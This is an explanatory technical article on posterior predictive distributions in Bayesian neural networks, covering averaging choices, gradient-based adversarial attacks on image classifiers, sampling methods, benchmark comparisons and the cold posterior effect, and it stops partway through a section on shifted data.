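# Posterior predictive distributions of Bayesian neural networks in attacks, audits and evaluation

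## What is a posterior predictive distribution, and how is it computed for a neural network?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a fixed value for each one. To classify an input, the network processes it under many weight settings drawn from that distribution and averages the resulting class probabilities. These averages form the posterior predictive distribution, which is the distribution over possible labels for a new input, given the training data and the model's assumptions. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prediction based on a single best estimate of an unknown quantity ignores the uncertainty about that quantity and tends to be too narrow. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed this approach for neural networks in the 1990s.

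The posterior predictive distribution is relevant to security because small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make an ordinary classifier give a wrong label with high confidence. Researchers disagree about whether averaging over weights helps. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued from a theorem and experiments that it does. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, re-examined the favourable results, attributed them to implementation errors, and broke every Bayesian network they tested with fairly simple attacks. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, still list lower sensitivity to attacks among the properties of Bayesian networks. Much of the dispute depends on which quantity the classifier averages and which quantity the attacker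 differentiates.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Consider a classifier with $K$ classes. For an input $x$, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, a network with weights $\theta$ computes $K$ real-valued scores $f_1(x;\theta),\dots,f_K(x;\theta)$, known as logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(y=k\mid x,\theta)=\frac{e^{f_k(x;\theta)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x;\theta)}}.$$

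With two classes, only the difference $z=f_1-f_2$ matters. The probability of class 1 is then $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and conversely $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

A Bayesian treatment starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero for every weight. The training set $\mathcal{D}$ contains $N$ pairs of inputs and labels, and the likelihood measures how well a given weight setting accounts for those labels. If the labels are independent once the weights are known, the likelihood is a product, and Bayes' rule combines it with the prior into the posterior:

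$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)}{\int p(\theta')\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

Because the likelihood is a product over examples, small differences in fit compound quickly. Suppose only two weight settings are possible and the prior gives them equal probability. One assigns probability 0.9 to each correct training label, and the other assigns 0.8. After ten examples, the better setting has about 76% of the posterior mass. After a hundred, the odds in its favour exceed 100,000 to one. In real networks, however, a great many different weight settings fit the training set about equally well, so the posterior spreads over all of them.

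A prior over weights is hard to interpret directly. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) say in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that it has no meaning in isolation, and that what matters is the distribution over functions that the prior and the architecture produce together. The same Gaussian prior over weights makes different functions likely in a convolutional network than in a fully connected one.

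### The average and its Monte Carlo estimate

The posterior predictive distribution weights the prediction of every possible $\theta$ by its posterior density and adds the results:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta.$$

This formula follows from the sum and product rules of probability, as Wilson and Izmailov point out, so it is not specific to neural networks. If we repeatedly draw a weight setting from the posterior and then draw a label from that network's softmax output, the posterior predictive probability of a class is the long-run frequency with which that class is drawn. Many papers call this distribution the Bayesian model average. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), for example, uses the name for the averaged vector of output probabilities.

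For a neural network the integral has no closed form. Practitioners therefore replace it with an average over $S$ posterior samples:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,\theta_s),\qquad \theta_s\sim p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}).$$

In practice this means drawing and storing $S$ sets of weights once. For each new input, the classifier makes one forward pass with each set of weights, applies the softmax to each set of logits, and averages the $S$ probability vectors. The predicted label is the class with the highest average probability.

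The estimate has random error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$ when the draws are independent. If the probability of a class has a standard deviation of 0.35 across the posterior, the standard error is about 0.11 with ten samples and about 0.035 with a hundred. If an input's two most probable classes differ by a few percentage points, its predicted label can therefore change from one set of samples to the next.

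Drawing the samples is the most computationally demanding step. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that converges to the exact posterior, and spread the computation over 512 specialised processors. It reports that a single sample can require tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Most work instead uses approximate inference, such as variational inference or Monte Carlo dropout, which draws weights from a distribution $q(\theta)$ that takes less computation to sample. Increasing $S$ then reduces the sampling noise but not the error in $q$, because the average converges to the predictive distribution under $q$ rather than under the exact posterior.

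The same HMC experiments give a reason to judge samplers by their predictions. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran several independent chains and computed $\hat{R}$, a diagnostic that compares the variance of the pooled samples with the variance inside each chain; values near 1 indicate that the chains have similar distributions. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had an $\hat{R}$ below 1.1, as did 98% on the IMDB film reviews. For some individual weights, $\hat{R}$ was very large. The chains evidently sampled different regions of weight space but produced similar predictions for most inputs. That is tolerable for a classifier, because users see only the predictions. It also means that collecting many distinct weight vectors may not improve the predictive average much, because two vectors that compute nearly the same function contribute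 little more than one.

### The point-estimate network as a limiting case

Ordinary training searches for one good weight setting. In Bayesian terms this setting is usually the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate,

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the negative of the cross-entropy training loss, and a Gaussian prior turns the second into a penalty on large weights. A point-estimate network then predicts with $p(y\mid x,\hat\theta)$. Replacing the posterior in the integral with a Dirac delta, a distribution with all of its mass at $\hat\theta$, gives the same prediction. This is true even when the training objective includes a prior. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) describes MAP training as betting everything on a single hypothesis, and treats averaging over weights, not the prior or Bayes' rule, as the distinguishing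 feature of the Bayesian approach.

The posterior predictive average and the point-estimate prediction are nearly the same if the posterior is sharply peaked or if all plausible weight settings agree about $x$. They differ when networks that fit the data well disagree about $x$. A point-estimate network's confidence comes only from the solution its training run reached, so it doesn't reflect that disagreement.

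### Averaging probabilities, logits or weights

Three operations are called averaging a network, but only one gives the posterior predictive distribution. For example, in a two-class problem, three posterior samples might assign class 1 the probabilities 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10 for the same input.

| Quantity averaged | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Mean | Resulting probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
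| Probability | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Logit $z$ | 2.94 | 0.41 | −2.20 | 0.38 | 0.595 |

Averaging the three networks' probabilities for class 1 gives 0.55, while averaging their logits and converting the mean back into a probability gives just under 0.60. The results differ because the softmax is nonlinear, so averaging before it generally gives a different answer from averaging after it. The posterior predictive probability is 0.55, because picking one of the three networks at random and drawing a label from it gives class 1 with probability 0.55.

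Averaging logits gives a different but well-defined quantity, as *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) shows. The logarithm of a softmax output equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, so averaging logits ranks the classes in the same order as averaging log-probabilities, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. In the example, the geometric means are about 0.385 for class 1 and 0.262 for class 2, and rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.595 for class 1.

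A geometric mean gives extreme outputs more weight than an arithmetic mean does, and this can change the predicted label as well as the confidence. Suppose the three samples give class 1 probabilities of 0.999, 0.40 and 0.05. Their average probability is 0.483, which favours class 2. Their average logit is 1.19, which corresponds to a probability of 0.77 for class 1, because the one very confident network outweighs the two that favour class 2.

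Some engineers want this behaviour. *HEDGE* (2026), a system of five models that detects AI-generated images, averages logits on the grounds that the softmax compresses large differences in evidence into probabilities that all lie close to 0 or 1. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compared the options on CREMA-D, a collection of video clips of acted emotions, using ensembles that mix models trained on different kinds of input. Logit averaging was the most accurate at every ensemble size from two to eight. Plain probability averaging was the least accurate, and probability averaging after calibrating each kind of model separately fell in between. This shows that logit averaging can be the better choice in some ensembles, but the models differed in kind and in calibration, so the result is weak evidence about samples from one posterior. Logit averaging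 also produces a different output from the posterior predictive, so a measurement made on the resulting classifier is not a measurement of the posterior predictive.

Notation can obscure whether probabilities or logits are being averaged. Carbone and colleagues write the Bayesian prediction as the mean of the sampled networks' outputs $f(x,w_i)$, where $w_i$ are the weights of the $i$-th network. This mean is the posterior predictive if $f$ outputs the softmax probabilities, but it is the average of the logits if a programmer takes $f$ to be the last layer before the softmax.

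Averaging the weights themselves departs further still. Consider a small network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, whose logit is

$$z=a_1\max(0,w_1x)+a_2\max(0,w_2x).$$

With $w=(1,-1)$ and $a=(3,-3)$, the logit at $x=1$ is 3 and the probability of class 1 is about 0.95. Swapping the two hidden units gives $w=(-1,1)$ and $a=(-3,3)$ and leaves the function unchanged. A prior that treats the units alike gives both settings the same posterior density. Averaging their probabilities or their logits still gives a probability of about 0.95, but averaging their weights gives all zeros, and a network with zero weights outputs 0.5 for every input.

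Weight averaging is useful when the solutions lie close together. Wilson and Izmailov describe stochastic weight averaging, which takes the mean of the weights visited late in a single training run. The resulting network can stand in for a local ensemble and needs only one forward pass at test time, but it is still a point estimate.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An adversarial example is an input $\tilde x=x+\eta$ that lies very close to a natural input $x$ and yet receives the wrong label. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ states how close, and a budget means nothing without a norm. Most of the work on images uses the maximum norm, $\|\eta\|_\infty=\max_i|\eta_i|$, so that $\varepsilon=0.1$ allows every pixel to move by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that does the most damage to a loss $L$, usually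 the cross-entropy $L(\theta,x,y)=-\log p(y\mid x,\theta)$ of the true label:

$$\eta^*=\arg\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\eta,y).$$

This problem is hard to solve exactly for a deep network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved a linear approximation of it. Near $x$, the loss changes by roughly $\eta\cdot\nabla_xL$, where $\nabla_xL$ is the input gradient. Each pixel contributes its own term to this sum, so the best response is to move every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. The outcome is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

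$$\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

FGSM is effective because the inputs have many dimensions. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the attack shifts the logit by $\varepsilon mn$. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so with $m=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ the logit shifts by 3.9, which can lower a probability of 0.95 to about 0.27. For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget because the logit is exactly linear in the input. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and with $\varepsilon=0.25$ its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. With the same budget, a deeper network classifying all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

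For deep networks one linear step is only a rough guide. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was built to be fast and not to find the smallest or best perturbation, and that versions with several small steps do better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard multi-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method:

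$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The attack starts at a random point within the budget, takes a step of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. After each step, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. If a pixel began at 0.50 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.10, a step to 0.62 becomes 0.60. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the best any gradient-based attack can do. The evidence covers only the networks they examined, and they allow that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

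Both formulas require $\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)$, so the attacker needs white-box access, which means knowing the architecture and weights and being able to differentiate through the network. For a Bayesian classifier, white-box access also includes the posterior samples or the distribution that generates them. An attacker without white-box access can run a transfer attack by computing the gradient on a substitute network with weights $\theta'$ and submitting the resulting input to the target.

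Robust accuracy is the share of $n$ test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_k\,p(k\mid\tilde x_i,\theta)=y_i\Big],\qquad\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

Robust accuracy depends on the perturbation budget, the norm, the attack and the attacker's access. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their best CIFAR-10 network against white-box attacks and more than 64% against transfer attacks. Later defences have long since exceeded these figures, but the gap illustrates how much access matters. Robust accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, because a stronger attack may find damaging perturbations that a weaker one missed. A high value can therefore reflect either a robust classifier or a poor search.

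### What uncertainty about the weights leaves out

The posterior describes uncertainty about $\theta$ within one model, so any error in that model carries over to the integral. Wilson and Izmailov note that the averaging assumes that one weight setting is correct and that the data have not yet revealed which. If no setting is correct, more data do not help. Suppose that class 1 occupies the interval from −1 to 1, that inputs fall evenly between −2 and 2, and that the model is a logistic regression with a single slope and intercept. The best fit has a slope of zero and gives a probability of 0.5 everywhere. As the data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on that fit, and the predictive distribution approaches 0.5 for every input, even though the input fully determines the label.

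Statisticians call an analysis M-closed when the true process is among the candidates and M-open when it is not. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) shows that in the M-open case, a Bayesian average over whole models eventually settles on the single candidate closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes from this that a concentrated posterior is not evidence of an adequate model, and recommends separately checking the model's predictions against the data. It adds that stacking, which chooses the candidates' weights by cross-validation, can predict better in M-open cases. Neural networks are more flexible than logistic regression, so this problem is less acute for them, but the likelihood can still be wrong, for example when it treats duplicated or mislabelled examples as independent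 and correct.

A poor prior can also cause problems, because Bayesian averaging is optimal only if the prior is correct. Sheinkman and Wade ask that a prior be interpretable, avoid concentrating on a small part of weight space, and allow feasible inference. Gaussian priors on individual weights are used mostly because they make inference feasible. The choice of prior often matters little on test data similar to the training data, and in the HMC experiments on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, predictions were fairly insensitive to the prior's scale. The prior matters far more for weights about which the training data carry no information.

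*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson et al., 2021) shows how a posterior that is correct for its training data can predict poorly when the inputs change. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so the first-layer weights attached to them are always multiplied by zero and never affect the likelihood. If the prior treats each such weight as independent of the rest, its posterior is identical to its prior. A test image with bright corners then multiplies nonzero pixel values by weights drawn from the prior, and the prediction deteriorates. MAP training drives the same weights to zero, so it ignores the corners. The predictive formula cannot account for the change in inputs because it takes $x$ as given and contains no model of where $x$ came from.

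Uncertainty also does not reliably widen when inputs move outside the training range. Sheinkman and Wade fitted a model to the central region of a one-dimensional curve and tested it outside that region. For wide networks sampled with HMC, the intervals for the underlying function almost never contained its true value. They suspect that their chains explored the posterior poorly, which may explain some of the failure. An adversarial perturbation also changes the inputs after training. The change is usually much smaller than in a corrupted or unfamiliar image, but the attacker chooses its direction.

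## How does averaging over weights change predictions on ordinary and shifted data?

On test inputs that resemble the training data, a network that averages over posterior samples is usually more accurate than a network with one set of weights, and it gives the correct labels higher probability. On corrupted images the averaged network can do worse than the single one, and the sampler closest to the exact posterior can do worst. Both effects depend heavily on the method used to obtain the weights.

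### How each method obtains its samples

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle and the negative log posterior,

$$U(\theta)=-\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)-\log p(\theta),$$

as the particle's potential energy. Each iteration gives the particle a random momentum and simulates its motion in many small steps. The sampler then accepts or rejects the end point, depending on how much the simulation changed the total energy, which exact motion would conserve. This last step makes the exact posterior the long-run distribution of the chain. Long trajectories help because they carry the particle far from its starting point, so that successive samples differ. In their HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues set the trajectory length to $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, that comes to 70,248 steps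 per sample, and every step needs the gradient over the whole training set. Their CIFAR-10 run cost as much as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. Even so, no finite run can guarantee that the chain has visited every region with substantial posterior mass.

Stochastic-gradient samplers reduce the cost by estimating the gradient from a small batch of examples. The simplest one, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), adds Gaussian noise to each training step:

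$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{h}{2}\nabla\tilde U(\theta_t)+\sqrt{h}\,\xi_t,\qquad \xi_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),$$

where $\tilde U$ is the batch estimate of $U$ and $h$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient HMC (SGHMC) adds momentum. Cyclical versions alternate between large steps, which reach new regions, and small steps, which sample the region just reached. These methods generally skip the accept-reject step, and the batch noise shifts their long-run distribution away from the posterior.

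Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, measured that shift on ten-dimensional test distributions with known correct answers. On a Gaussian much wider in some directions than in others, with gradient noise that also varied by direction, the normalised squared bias was about 0.18 for both SGLD and SGHMC, compared with 0.0001 for a sampler using exact gradients. Rescaling the gradients so that the noise was about equal in every direction reduced the bias to 0.038, still far from exact.

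Variational inference turns sampling into optimisation. The mean-field version gives every weight its own independent Gaussian and adjusts all the means and variances to maximise the evidence lower bound,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Maximising this bound is equivalent to minimising the divergence from $q$ to the posterior. The procedure works with ordinary backpropagation, but it doubles the number of learnable parameters, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes, because each weight now has a mean and a spread.

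Treating the weights as independent can make the approximate posterior much too narrow. If two weights each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the best independent Gaussian gives each of them a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}\approx0.44$, less than half the correct value. The Gaussian also has a single peak, whereas the posterior of a neural network has many.

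Function-space variational inference replaces the penalty on weights with a penalty on outputs. It compares the predictions of $q$ at a chosen set of inputs with those of a prior over functions. An engineer can then specify that predictions should be uncertain on unrelated photographs, for example, which is hard to express as a prior over weights. The penalty applies only at the chosen inputs, so behaviour elsewhere depends on how the network generalises. Practical versions usually still draw weights from a Gaussian, and often approximate the network as linear around its mean weights to make the penalty computable.

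The Laplace approximation begins with an ordinary trained network $\hat\theta$ and fits a Gaussian around it:

$$q(\theta)=\mathcal{N}\big(\hat\theta,\,H^{-1}\big),\qquad H=\nabla^2U(\hat\theta).$$

The matrix $H$ measures how sharply $U$ curves, so weights can vary widely in directions where the loss barely rises. For a network with 11 million weights, $H$ would have more than $10^{14}$ entries, so practitioners keep only its diagonal, a block structure, or the part that belongs to the last layer. The resulting approximation describes one peak of the posterior, and is poor if the loss there is far from quadratic.

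SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) extends the weight averaging that Wilson and Izmailov describe. It continues training at a fairly high learning rate, records the weights along the way, and fits a Gaussian to their mean and covariance. The Gaussian's width therefore depends on the learning rate and batch size as well as the posterior.

Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest method to add to an existing network. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the units during training, and this method leaves it on at test time, so each forward pass uses a different thinned network. If the engineer chooses a fixed dropout rate, it stays the same as data accumulate, even though the exact posterior narrows. All the thinned networks come from the same trained weights, so the samples include only variations on one solution.

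### Accuracy, likelihood and calibration on CIFAR-10

Papers in this literature often report accuracy, test log-likelihood and calibration. The test log-likelihood, which recent papers often call the log pointwise predictive density (LPPD), is the mean, over test inputs, of the log probability that the averaged prediction assigns to the true label. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

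Because the logarithm is concave, the negative log-likelihood loss of the averaged prediction can never exceed the average loss of the sampled networks. In the earlier example, three posterior samples gave class 1 a mean probability of 0.55. If class 1 is the true label, the loss of the averaged prediction is $-\ln0.55\approx0.60$, while the average loss of the three networks is about 0.95. This doesn't guarantee that averaging improves on a point-estimate network, because training selects the point estimate for its good fit, and a typical posterior sample fits less well.

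A 2021 HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues is still the main reference for how large the improvement is. They trained a 20-layer convolutional network on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, without data augmentation, and drew 720 posterior samples from three HMC chains. They compared HMC with a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a deep ensemble of 50 separately trained networks, mean-field variational inference with 50 samples, and several stochastic-gradient samplers. They also measured how closely each method reproduced the HMC predictions. Agreement is the share of test images that both methods label the same way. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, which gives a practical limit on how closely the other methods can be expected to match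 HMC.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy, corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% |
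| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |

On clean images, HMC was about six percentage points more accurate than the single network, and most of the stochastic-gradient samplers nearly matched it. Mean-field variational inference was only three points more accurate than the single network. HMC also had the highest log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the IMDB film reviews.

The single network was the worst calibrated and far too confident, while all the averaged predictors were somewhat underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble and mean-field variational inference were the best calibrated, but the stochastic-gradient samplers matched HMC's confidence levels more closely. Good calibration is therefore poor evidence that a method approximates the posterior well.

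Individual posterior samples can be badly overconfident even when their average is not. For some test images, the HMC chain moved between weight settings that gave the true label a probability near 1 and settings that gave it a probability near 0. Averaging these conflicting predictions produces moderate confidence.

Bayesian averaging's six-point accuracy gain is over a weaker baseline than an engineer would normally deploy. The HMC study left out random crops and reflections because they have no clean interpretation as a likelihood, but they usually make a single image classifier considerably more accurate.

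### The disputed status of deep ensembles

A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their predicted probabilities. Wilson and Izmailov argued that ensembles approximate the Bayesian model average, although the procedure never refers to a posterior and many researchers treat ensembles as a non-Bayesian competitor. The table gives this argument some support, since the ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than were those of mean-field variational inference, which is generally accepted as Bayesian. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also calls ensembles an implicit approximation to the Bayesian average, and describes them as the empirical state of the art for models too large for sampling or variational inference.

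Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, accept that ensembles are a strong baseline but argue that they validly approximate the posterior only in special cases. They object mainly that an ensemble has no principled weights for its members and no uncertainty around each of them. As members are added without limit, the ensemble's prediction converges to an average over the end points that training reaches from random initialisations. A solution that training often reaches counts heavily in this average even if little posterior mass surrounds it, and the width of the region around each solution does not directly affect its weight. More HMC samples, by contrast, bring the average closer to the posterior predictive.

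Both positions are compatible with the evidence, because close predictions on one test set do not establish convergence to the posterior. This matters for security evaluations because a result obtained on a deep ensemble may predict how another averaged classifier behaves on ordinary images, but the two classifiers can behave differently on inputs that are less like the training data.

### What newer samplers add

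Much recent work combines the two approaches by training an ensemble first and then starting one sampling chain from each member. The chains begin in regions of high posterior density, so they don't have to find one first. Sommer and Rügamer report that the sampling stage now takes about as long as the initial training, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times longer. In their example, which used a very small network on a small regression task, a deep ensemble needed 35 members to match one chain of 1,000 samples.

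Sommer and colleagues tested their sampler, pSMILE, in this way on two image tasks. They used an 11-million-parameter convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 22-million-parameter vision transformer on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The Brier score in the table is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Task | Method | LPPD | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
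| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 90.0% | 0.155 |
| CIFAR-10 | SGLD, cyclical | −0.258 | 91.4% | 0.126 |
| CIFAR-10 | SGHMC | −0.291 | 91.0% | 0.139 |
| CIFAR-10 | pSMILE | −0.260 | 91.4% | 0.126 |
| Imagenette | Deep ensemble | −0.986 | 76.9% | 0.337 |
| Imagenette | SGLD, cyclical | −0.782 | 76.4% | 0.333 |
| Imagenette | SGHMC | −0.784 | 75.8% | 0.344 |
| Imagenette | pSMILE | −0.771 | 77.3% | 0.311 |

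On CIFAR-10, the change in LPPD from the ensemble to pSMILE corresponds to a rise in the geometric mean of the true label's probability from 0.74 to 0.77. On Imagenette, the rise is from 0.37 to 0.46. Accuracy on Imagenette barely changes, and falls slightly for two of the samplers, so most of the benefit there is in the probabilities rather than the labels. The older cyclical SGLD matched pSMILE on CIFAR-10, so the improvement there does not depend on the new algorithm. These comparisons do not include a single network, so they measure what sampling adds to an ensemble but do not show what averaging adds to a point estimate.

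*Position* includes one result that bears more directly on the second question. On CIFAR-10 with a 73-million-parameter convolutional network, sampling had a negative log-likelihood of 0.31 and scored 0.005 on a measure of calibration error, compared with 0.56 and 0.014 for stochastic weight averaging.

The case for sampling looks weaker on tabular data. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) started two samplers from the members of deep ensembles on 30 classification datasets, with networks of four sizes. One, pSMILE, improved the LPPD by between 0.07% and 0.42%. For the medium-sized network, it helped on only 12 or 13 of the 30 datasets, and the change was not statistically significant. The other, an adaptive form of SGHMC, mostly made no difference or lowered the LPPD, by as much as 1.12%. An extensive search found no settings that let it move away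 from its starting point without losing performance, and a sampler that barely moves returns something close to the original ensemble.

Some of the enthusiasm comes from people with a stake in the methods, since Sommer and Rügamer are among the developers of pSMILE. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) also found sampling better than the Laplace approximation and mean-field variational inference on regression and image tasks, but it used the same family of samplers. The agreement across these papers is therefore stronger evidence for that family than for sampling in general.

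Sampling also shifts computation from training to prediction. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as much computation per prediction as an ordinary one, even when the passes run in parallel.

### The cold posterior effect

If the posterior is the right distribution to average over, deliberately distorting it should make predictions worse. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found the opposite. They introduced a temperature $T$ and sampled from

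$$p_T(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\propto e^{-U(\theta)/T}.$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution, and as $T$ approaches zero all the mass moves to the MAP estimate. Cooling has the same effect as counting every training example $1/T$ times and raising the prior to the power $1/T$. In the earlier example of two competing weight settings, cooling to $T=0.1$ makes ten training examples count as a hundred, so nearly all the posterior mass moves to the better setting.

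On CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy and cross-entropy improved markedly once the temperature $T$ fell below 0.1. The average over weights did worse than a single SGD network at $T=1$ but better at $T=10^{-4}$. On IMDB the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that four earlier sampling papers had used low temperatures, two of them inadvertently. Papers on variational inference had done the equivalent by shrinking the KL term in the evidence lower bound, in one case by a factor of up to 100,000.

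Wenzel and colleagues used new diagnostics to test the obvious explanation, a poor sampler, and found no sign of serious error. On synthetic data whose labels came from the model's own prior, their sampler agreed closely with HMC, and both performed best at $T=1$. These results suggested a mismatch between the assumed model and real image data.

Izmailov and colleagues then reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with the original code but without data augmentation, and the effect disappeared. Augmentation produces many altered copies of each image, but the likelihood still counts one observation per image, so a lower temperature may partly correct the count. This explanation fits images better than text. On IMDB, their HMC sampler gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood at $T=1$, unlike the stochastic-gradient sampler in the earlier result, and augmentation does not obviously account for that difference.

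Another explanation is curation. The makers of a benchmark often keep only images on which several annotators agree. If four people independently chose the same label, its likelihood is $p(y\mid x,\theta)^4$ rather than $p(y\mid x,\theta)$, which for the likelihood term is equivalent to $T=1/4$. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) points out that curation accounts for only part of the effect. It studies the effect using a bound on test performance for linearised networks, with temperature as an explicit parameter in the bound.

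*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) tested the three factors separately and could reproduce the cold posterior effect with any one of them alone, so the effect probably has no single cause. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data less closely than the model could. The separate causes may share this condition. On this account, lowering the temperature is a reasonable repair.

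Current evidence does not support the claim that accurate Bayesian averaging is generally worse than ordinary training, which is the strong reading of the 2020 result. Comparing published classifiers is still a problem, because networks sampled at $T=10^{-4}$ and at $T=1$ may both be called "Bayesian neural networks", even though the former average over a far narrower set of weights.

### Why faithful averaging can fail on shifted data

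The ranking in the first table reverses on corrupted images. HMC, the most accurate method on clean CIFAR-10, was the least accurate on the same images with added noise, blur or other damage. It did worse on some corruptions than its average across them shows. In their paper on covariate shift (a change in the distribution of inputs), Izmailov and colleagues report 44% accuracy for HMC and 69% for the MAP network at the most severe level of pixelation.

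In their MNIST experiments, a Bayesian convolutional network with a heavy-tailed Laplace prior (unrelated to the Laplace approximation) did no better than guessing on images with added brightness or fog, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. But Bayesian networks held up well under rotation, scaling and shear. On STL-10, a different collection of natural images, they beat the MAP network but lost to the ensemble.

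The MNIST corner pixels described earlier are a special case of the mechanism. Suppose that every training input satisfies $v\cdot x=0$ for some unit vector $v$, so that the data never vary in that direction. The incoming weights of a first-layer neuron can be split as

$$w=w_{\parallel}+s\,v,$$

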